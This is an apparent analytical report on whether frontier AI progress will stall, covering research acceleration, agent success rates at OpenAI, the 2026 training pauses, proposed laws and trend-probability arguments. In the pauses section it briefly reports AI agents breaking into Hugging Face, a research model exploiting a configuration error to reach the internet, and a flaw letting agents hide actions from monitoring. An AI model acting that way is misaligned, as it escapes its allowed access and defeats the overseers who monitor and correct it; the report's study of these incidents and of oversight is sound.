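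Algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. If they normally supply half of that growth and training computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If they supply two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for other causes of the acceleration and uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

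Cotra then assumes the Cobb–Douglas case, in which labour and experiments matter about equally. With no additional computing power, making research two to three times as productive takes four to nine times as much labour. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they also need more and more help to maintain the faster pace, which raises her rough estimate to tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues to coordinate.

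Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure and twice what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But self-reports are weak evidence, and other estimates are lower:

- In a survey on AI use from May 2026, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. METR had doubts about even these figures.
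- Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents at Anthropic more than doubled researchers' total output by the second quarter of 2026, because employees were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption. If labour and experiments were complements with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research output at a given level of computing power, so a threefold speed-up would require more experiments. If METR is right that AI caused most of a twofold acceleration, then experiments probably aren't a severe limit yet, unless Anthropic also increased its experiments faster than before.

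### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cotra expects more capable models to speed up researchers further, and argues that naively extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That would correspond to the first column of the doubling table. But the rate of progress could also double just once, then stay at the new level or fall.

Naam's data on everyday work inside AI companies suggest weaker feedback. OpenAI's models succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and Google's succeed on 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes. Extrapolating from capability scores and METR's benchmark gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed newcomers to the work, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for this still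 leaves at least a threefold gap for OpenAI and a fourfold gap for Google.

The trend matters more for the feedback, because rapid growth would soon close a gap of that size. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If benchmark gains bring only small gains in real research, φ is low and progress is more likely to fade. Naam's earlier claim that additional agents bring logarithmic returns or worse has the same implication, because each doubling of agents would add at most a fixed amount of research, while the work needed for the next improvement might double.

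These results are consistent with METR's. AI that reliably completes only short tasks can save researchers a lot of time if they hand over hundreds of them, and METR found that most of the benefit at Anthropic comes from assistance. But people would still have to choose the tasks and check the results, and their time could become the next bottleneck. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, and five months at one company is a short period for judging a trend.

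Anthropic's next few models should provide a better test. If AI has caused a one-time increase, the AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year or slow down. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration, the yearly gain should keep growing without staff or computing power growing correspondingly faster.

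## Regulation, pauses and agreements to slow down

AI progress could also level off because people decide to stop it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training, held back finished models and called for limits on the whole industry. Such measures can slow growth in computing power, improvement in the best internal models, or improvement in the models available to the public. Withholding a finished model doesn't by itself slow the frontier, which includes unreleased models.

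### What each measure would slow

| Measure | What it slows first | What can keep rising |
|---|---|---|
| Law that blocks training above a threshold | Internal capability | Models in countries without the law |
| Law that delays releases | Public releases | Internal capability |
| A company's own pause | That company's internal capability | Competitors' models |
| Agreement between companies | The members' internal capability | Everyone else's models |
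| Agreement between states | Computation or internal capability, depending on its terms | Secret projects |
| Export controls on chips | Computation in the countries cut off | The frontier elsewhere |
| Local limits on data centres | Computation, after months or years | Computation at other sites |

Limits on computation alone would probably not cause a plateau. If a law capped training runs at their present size and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow tenfold in about two years. It would grow more slowly if, as some evidence suggests, many new methods help only in larger runs.

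When only some developers stop, the frontier stays flat until another catches up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On these figures, a pause by one company could hold the frontier still for a few months, and a halt by all the American companies could hold it still for perhaps a year. The delay could be longer if the followers depend on copying the leader.

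Delaying a model's release has mixed effects on later progress. The company can still use the model for its own research, and it doesn't need to use computing power to serve customers. But it earns nothing from the model, so a long delay would eventually leave less money for data centres.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise,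 for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and fixed flaws that its agents found when told to try to break out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of the frontier models.

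OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. But OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. If that model is at least as capable as the shelved one, the public waited at most eight weeks longer than planned.

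Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it may extend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presents the delay as a voluntary step towards the law he wants and does not attribute it to any particular incident.

The ECI has lately risen by about 15 points a year. The last column below shows how much it would normally rise during each interruption:

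| Interruption | Length | What it affected | Normal ECI gain in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | Internal models | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Internal models | 0.5 points |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | up to 8 weeks | Public releases | up to 2.3 points |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | at least 6 weeks | Internal models | at least 1.7 points |

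The real losses from the two OpenAI pauses were probably smaller, because the pauses covered only part of the company's work. Even a loss of 2.3 points would be too small to detect in the index, since Epoch's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score is about 7 points wide. Competitors also kept going. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November.

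### When public models stall and internal ones don't

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. It already had several unreleased models, and The Indian Express identifies these as the models behind the acceleration that METR found.

Suppose a company's best internal model gains 16 points a year and normally reaches the public three months later. In month 6 the company stops releasing models for six months:

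| Month | Best internal model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 156 |
| 3 | 164 | 160 |
| 6 | 168 | 164 |
| 9 | 172 | 164 |
| 12 | 176 | 164 |
| 15 | 180 | 176 |

The public sees a plateau and then a 12-point jump, although nothing changed inside the company. Conversely, a company that has stopped training can keep releasing models it finished earlier, so the effect of Anthropic's delayed pretraining should appear in its products only later in 2027, if at all. A stagnation forecast based on public scores therefore needs a period long enough to rule out a temporary hold on releases.

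### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement, and to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

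That would be a slowdown, not a plateau. If those capabilities were 30 ECI points away, reaching them would take two years at the present rate of 15 points a year. Adding two years would halve the rate to 7.5 points a year, close to the rate before April 2024.

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for a law, though Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Under the proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation, and a company could cross a threshold only if its safety measures had improved to match. He leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency.

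The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The 14-day wait causes little disruption, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

A waiting period matters most if AI research starts to accelerate itself. With a 90-day wait, a new model can help build its successor only about four times a year. A 60-day wait allows six of these rounds, and a 14-day wait allows 26. If each round doubled capability on some scale, capability could double at most once every three months under the 90-day wait, so growth could be fast and exponential but couldn't keep speeding up. The limit would be weaker if companies could make larger gains in each round, or avoid the rule by releasing a series of slightly better models.

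Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that a runaway process would take six more generations. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks to that process, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

### Pachocki's limit on capability

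Pachocki's proposal of 22 November comes closer to a deliberate plateau. In the OpenAI essay that disclosed the company's perplexity scores, he asks developers to agree on a capability limit that none will exceed until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for exceeding it is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Once developers met the condition, they would agree on the next limit.

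The plateau would last as long as the safety research took. Pachocki doesn't give a value for the limit. He also doesn't say who would verify that developers had met the condition, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out, citing Reuters.

He wants to base the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. The other measurements are essential because a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

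Perplexity has an advantage over computation as a basis for a limit, since it also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. Zvi quotes Cotra, who considers it a natural quantity to track and limit. Microsoft could publish a comparable score because OpenAI let it use the same test text. Anthropic prefers tests of capability and hasn't published a score. Zvi suggests that securities law may restrict what Anthropic can disclose until 14 December because it has just sold shares to the public.

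### Competition and verification

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that case, the capabilities available to the public would level off while those inside the companies kept improving.

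Each company has a strong reason to continue if it expects the others to. Anthropic's own share prospectus states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi notes. Binding agreements between competitors may also need government help, because competition law restricts agreements to limit output. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that the company calling for restraint is currently winning the race. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries instead that rules for frontier companies would protect the incumbents and give unaccountable officials too much power.

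Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. METR has had six researchers with employee-like access inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Such evaluators could check whether a company is observing a waiting period or training a model above a limit, provided the company shows them everything. In METR's earlier assessment, a few of its requests for data were refused. Even a company that wants to comply may not know everything its models do. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

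Verifying agreements between states is harder. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown. Inspectors can count missiles and could find large data centres, but they would need access to the machines to tell whether a data centre is training a frontier model or serving customers. Algorithms can also be copied without leaving any trace visible from outside.

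The governments that would have to agree don't seem to want a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could make later agreements easier but doesn't limit anything.

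### What the law restricts

No law in force in the European Union or the United States limits the capability of a model or the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Grok 4's training took about 50 times that many operations, which the Act did not forbid. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to fine developers and to have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Using these powers would affect European releases first.

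California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but developers don't need permission to train or release a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for mandatory federal testing, which would have gone further than Trump's executive order. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to regulate themselves. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called it "morally binding".

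American export controls limit computation by restricting which AI chips companies can sell to China. As long as American companies lead, these controls slow Chinese companies without slowing the frontier. They may make a voluntary slowdown easier, because a larger lead gives American companies more time before Chinese ones catch up. Local permit requirements can also delay computation, as with the gas turbines at Colossus 2, but companies can build elsewhere.

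Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a stricter measure, a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of some AI law. But Trump can veto bills, so until January 2029 a federal limit needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

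### Delay, slowdown or plateau

More delays of a few weeks are almost certain, since companies have already accepted several and the incidents that prompted them are likely to recur. On their own, such delays set AI progress back slightly without changing its pace afterwards.

A lower growth rate is possible before 2029 but less likely than not. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days could cause one if AI-driven research would otherwise accelerate. An American law might be enough at first because American companies are ahead, but Chinese developers would probably catch up within a year or so if the slowdown were severe.

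A deliberate, lasting plateau is unlikely in this period. The United States and China would both have to accept a limit and enforce it on every company able to reach the frontier. The limit would have to cover gains from RL and longer thinking as well as pretraining, and inspectors would need access to unreleased models. It would also have to stay in place even if developers met the safety conditions, or those conditions would have to be very hard to meet. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security incidents, so the most plausible route to such an agreement is a far more damaging incident that alarms both governments at once.

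## Whether different abilities rise and stall together

Frontier capability as a whole levels off only if coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and all other AI abilities stop improving at about the same time. That is much more likely if these abilities depend on the same thing than if each has its own causes. Scores on different benchmarks share a strong common factor, but data from inside AI companies show large differences between kinds of work.

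### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test results more than a century ago and attributed it to a general factor of intelligence.

Two tests can correlate even if neither skill helps with the other. Suppose five models take a coding test and a law test. On both, a model's expected score is 10 + 15 × its general ability, and quirks of its training add or subtract a few points:

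| Model | General ability | Coding score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 29 | 28 |
| B | 2 | 36 | 34 |
| C | 3 | 55 | 55 |
| D | 4 | 66 | 76 |
| E | 5 | 89 | 82 |

The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. After subtracting the expected scores, the remaining quirks have a correlation of zero, so general ability explains the whole relationship between the tests.

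Researchers don't know the abilities in advance, so they have to work backwards from the scores. The simplest version of the method uses this formula:

score = test average + loading × ability + residual

The loading is how strongly a test score depends on the common ability, and the residual is the part of the score that the formula doesn't explain. A computer calculates the abilities and loadings that make the residuals as small as possible. The ECI works similarly but uses a logistic curve instead of a straight line.

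In the work by Ho and colleagues that led to the ECI, a single number per model accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with the most data. Under the straight-line formula, two tests that each had 71% of their variation explained by that number would correlate at about 0.71. The other 29% includes luck and differences in how people ran the tests, as well as separate abilities.

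New models also tend to beat their predecessors on most things at once. Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's autumn 2026 model is much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in essentially all ways. But he complains that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and with another on others, so that Argon always won. Such selective comparisons make abilities seem to rise together more than they do.

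### What a common factor leaves open

The 71% comes from comparing models of very different ages. Any two abilities that have improved since 2023 will correlate across such a group, whatever made them improve. Suppose that across several years of models, general ability (the common factor) contributes a standard deviation of 20 points to scores, and strengths specific to one test contribute 5. Squaring these gives variances of 400 and 25, so general ability explains 400 out of 425, or 94%. Among models released within a few months of each other, general ability might contribute a standard deviation of only 5 points. It would then explain just half of the variation, even though the specific strengths are as large as before.

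A common factor also doesn't identify a cause. It could reflect larger training runs, better data or longer thinking, and developers often change several of these together. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models, heavier use of RL and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, around the time that time horizons, mathematics scores and the ECI began rising faster.

This is good evidence that a single change in how developers build models can speed up progress on several measures at once. A shared shortage could presumably slow several at once. But the change didn't affect WeirdML scores. Epoch AI says developers had deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, and the change may have helped less with work that is harder to check than those.

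### Different levels, similar growth

In July 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and datasets. The best models had horizons of very roughly one to three hours on scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. If both double every four months, computer use is about two years behind the other abilities.

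The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. The software is a different kind of system from a language model, and its developers can't simply adopt the methods that improve chatbots. METR had to estimate many of the human completion times, so the growth rates are more reliable than the individual horizons.

Two abilities can therefore be at very different levels even though the same cause drives progress in both. An AI's failure at a simple office task doesn't show that progress there has stalled, because the ability may just have started from a lower level. A forecaster would need results from the same task at several dates to show a stall.

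Frontier models perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call such uneven abilities "jagged" and propose measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses.

### How agents do on real research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two sets of results on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

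Success rates generally rose at several task lengths over those months. But researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

OpenAI published the second set on 18 November, in a follow-up also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

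Success varied widely by type of work. The next table combines figures from Infobae, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
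|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

The ranking doesn't follow the usual division between checkable and uncheckable work. Agents did worst on serving software, which programmers can test, but did well at communication, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. This is possibly because the tasks differ in length. Checking on a training run may take a person minutes, whereas changes to serving software can involve a large body of existing code and many machines. Success in a benchmark's small, self-contained coding tasks may be a poor predictor of success at such work.

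Research judgment seems to lag further behind. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review.

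Researchers still find agents very useful. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. By October the typical researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

The Russian report adds that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. A forecaster who saw only these index values would not know that agents still failed at three-quarters of the serving-software tasks.

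### Google's results and Naam's critique

Google published similar data with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, but the data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people are still involved.

Naam used both companies' data to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The horizons he predicts from capability scores are much longer, about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI. He also finds that the original "AI 2027" scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated real task lengths by more than a hundredfold.

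The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so the time based on OpenAI's unadjusted data is shorter. Such an adjustment can make a large difference. Suppose 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the other requests to reach 80% overall. With the slope used earlier for METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour reaches 80% success on 12-minute tasks, but 94% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes.

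Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the gap between 9 and 16 minutes isn't good evidence that OpenAI's agents are better. The two companies' researchers may also delegate different work.

The gap is far too large to dismiss, but METR's use of newcomers' times explains part of it, as Naam acknowledges. He adds that "AI 2027" had warned that benchmark times and real-world times might differ considerably. His predicted horizons also go beyond the range METR has measured well. The longest 80% horizon he takes from METR itself is four hours, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, but it is for another company's model, Claude Mythos Preview.

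Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend is more important for forecasting. However, OpenAI's published success rates give a different picture at 50%. One can draw METR's curve through the two task groups, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
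| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew faster than METR's long-run trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so the success curve flattened. The 80% values are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups, and they are close to Naam's adjusted figure partly by coincidence. Still, two people can look at the same agents and disagree about whether progress on real work is slow, depending on which horizon they use.

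The relevant horizon depends on the job. A researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, since she can discard the failures or try again. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed at least 80% of the time, and often far more. Slow growth in the 80% horizon would therefore mainly hold back full automation.

Changes in which tasks researchers give to agents could distort either trend. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of clear tasks and 20% of vague ones. If researchers become more ambitious and the share of vague tasks rises from 10% to 40%, overall success falls from 74% to 56% even though the agents have not changed. If researchers instead learn which tasks to avoid giving to agents, overall success rises, again without any change in the agents. Repeating a fixed sample of real tasks with each new model would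 remove this problem.

Naam's evidence about the present level of reliability is strong, and METR's broader tests support it. Naam's evidence about growth is much weaker, partly because OpenAI changed its methods between the two reports.

### How many independent trends are there?

If the same cause drives several measures, adding more of them brings little new information. Suppose n measures are equally noisy and every pair has a correlation of r. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent measures:

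effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If measures have a correlation of 0.71, ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to hardly more. With a correlation of 0.3, ten are equivalent to 2.7. The 1.4 figure is only an illustration, because the 0.71 comes from differences between models, while a forecast of stagnation depends on whether *growth* slows in several areas at the same time. The correlation between those slowdowns could be higher or lower.

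The main published trends, the ECI and METR's time horizon, also overlap because they cover many of the same models and depend heavily on coding and other work with checkable answers. Their joint rise is strong evidence that models are getting better at such work, but the two trends don't independently confirm that AI is getting better at everything.

The remaining differences between abilities mean that one area could stall for a long time. Suppose an index averages four kinds of work, all starting at 100. Coding and mathematics each gain 20 points a year, science gains 12, and work that needs judgment gains nothing. After three years the index has climbed steadily to 139, while judgment is still at 100. If the index left out judgment because it is expensive to grade, it would rise even faster.

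Which abilities stall first would depend on what developers run short of. If they ran out of useful tasks with checkable answers, coding and mathematics would probably slow before other abilities. If they couldn't find a good way to score judgment, coding and mathematics could keep improving for years while judgment lagged. A severe shortage of computing power would affect all of them, though abilities with improvements still available that need little computing power could keep rising for a while.

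## Does stagnation require many trends to bend at once?

Several inputs drive AI progress, and each has its own limits. One can argue that stagnation is improbable because all the inputs would have to run short together, or that continued growth is improbable because every input would have to keep up. Both arguments multiply probabilities for the individual inputs, so both can be badly wrong if the inputs depend on each other.

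### The argument from many trends

The argument against stagnation runs like this:

1. Frontier capability rises because of several inputs, such as spending on computing, better chips, training data and better algorithms.
2. Each input has its own trend, which is unlikely to bend within the next few years.
3. Frontier capability reaches a plateau only if all these trends bend at about the same time.
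4. A plateau within the next few years is therefore very improbable.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in exactly this form, so these premises are a reconstruction. The closest recent version is Mustafa Suleyman's *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026). Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now works at Microsoft, objects that sceptics point to single limits, such as energy or data, and overlook the "combined forces" behind the growth in computation. Between 2020 and 2024, leading chips became seven times as fast and their memory four times as fast. Developers also went from connecting 2 chips for a leading model in 2012 to building clusters of over 11,000 in 2024. He expects effective compute to grow another thousandfold by the end of 2028, or about 12-fold or 13-fold a year.

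In the Time magazine article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) names compute, data and algorithms as the inputs to AI progress. If data ran short, researchers could look for algorithms that need less of it. Henshall also quotes Amodei's estimate of "maybe a 10% chance" that a lack of data would interrupt scaling.

Neither author multiplies probabilities or says that every trend would have to bend. Henshall's article also supports a weaker conclusion than its title, because it gives a reason to expect progress to slow without stopping. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall that companies would at some point stop increasing their spending, after which computation would grow only as fast as hardware got cheaper.

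Suleyman's trends are less separate than they look. Faster chips, faster memory and larger clusters all increase computing power, and companies pay for them out of the same budgets. He writes that the trends "reinforce each other". This helps explain the rapid growth, but it also means a slowdown in one trend could slow the others.

### Working out the odds

Suppose there are four trends, and each has a 20% chance of bending in the next few years. If they are independent, the chance that all four bend is:

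0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

If four trends each have a 20% chance of bending, and they bend independently, the chance that all four bend is 1 in 625. If they always bend together, the chance is 20%, which is the maximum because all four can't bend more often than any one of them does. The same four estimates can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 125.

A common cause, meaning a single event or factor that bends several trends together, gives an answer in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that bends all four. To keep each trend's total chance at 20%, each must have an 11.1% chance of bending if the event doesn't happen, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 = 0.20. Then:

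P(all four bend) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111⁴ = 0.1001, or about 10%

Almost the whole 10% comes from the common cause. The chance that all four trends bend separately adds only about 0.01 percentage points.

| How the trends are related | All four bend | One, two or three bend | None bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16% | 59% | 41% |
| 10% chance of a common cause | 10% | 34% | 56% |
| Always bend together | 20% | 0% | 80% |

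Even an unlikely common cause greatly raises the chance that all four trends bend. If the cause has a probability of 2% instead of 10%, that chance is still 2.1%, or 13 times what it would be if the trends were independent.

Listing more trends does little to show that a plateau is unlikely. If ten trends are independent and each has a 20% chance of bending, the chance that all of them bend is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 10% chance of an event that bends all ten, that chance is at least 10%. Anyone who wants to show that a plateau is very unlikely therefore has to show that common causes are very unlikely.

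Trends can also bend one after another. Suppose the first of four trends has a 20% chance of bending, and each bend gives the next trend a 50% chance of following. The chance that all four bend is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. That is about 16 times as likely as if each trend had an independent 20% chance of bending, even though no single event affects all four.

### What could bend several trends together

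A collapse in funding is the most obvious common cause. Companies would buy fewer chips, hire fewer researchers, run fewer experiments and pay experts for fewer training tasks. Chip designers would lose some of the revenue that funds their next products. The four largest spenders already spend nearly all their operating cash flow on capital investment, so a loss of confidence among lenders could affect most of the inputs within a year or two.

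War could have a similar effect, especially if it cut off TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Existing data centres would keep running, so capability wouldn't fall, but computing power would almost stop growing until other factories could replace the lost production. A treaty that limited capability directly would deliberately hold back every input's contribution, but political obstacles make one unlikely before 2029.

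Slower growth in computing power could also slow algorithmic progress, without any sudden event. Epoch AI warns that researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new algorithms harder to find. A commenter on the forum post *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports the researcher Ege Erdil's argument that computing power drives algorithmic progress, so the two should slow together. The commenter thinks this is probably partly true. But some money that can't buy computing power may fund work on algorithms instead, which would push the two trends in opposite directions.

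AI's growing part in research is a further link, since a slowdown in capability also slows the growth of AI's help with new algorithms.

A common cause would also have to last. A funding collapse that ended after 18 months might cause a pause, but stagnation means a lasting plateau. That would take a shock severe enough to bend all the trends and long enough to keep them down, which is less likely than a crash in AI shares.

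### The mirror argument

Someone who expects a slowdown can use the same numbers. If each of four trends has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, then the chance that all of them hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41%

By this argument, the present rate of progress is more likely to end than to continue. With ten trends, the chance that all hold is only 11%.

A single trend can also bend for several reasons. Limited investment and limited chip-making capacity could each slow growth in computing power. If each has a 20% chance of doing so and the two are independent, the chance that at least one does is 36%. A 20% estimate of the chance that the trend slows would then be too low.

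The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument about bottlenecks. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. Suppose nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can become s times as fast, while the rest can't improve. The overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / s)

If s is 10, the algorithm becomes 5.3 times as fast, and if s is 100, 9.2 times. However large s gets, the algorithm can't become more than 10 times as fast. Thorstad says that some processes, such as building factories and power supplies, are unlikely to become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and that any one of them could delay the rest.

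He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which requires growth to keep accelerating over a very long range. His argument is weaker against a forecast of five more years of improvement, because that requires much less. He grants that the growing difficulty of finding good ideas may not seriously hinder small advances beyond current knowledge.

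Thorstad also compares bottlenecks to the O-ring model in economics, in which the components of growth multiply. The product falls to zero if any component does, but it can keep growing when one component merely stops improving. For example, if computation stays at 100 while algorithms triple every year from a starting value of 1, effective compute grows from 100 to 300 to 900.

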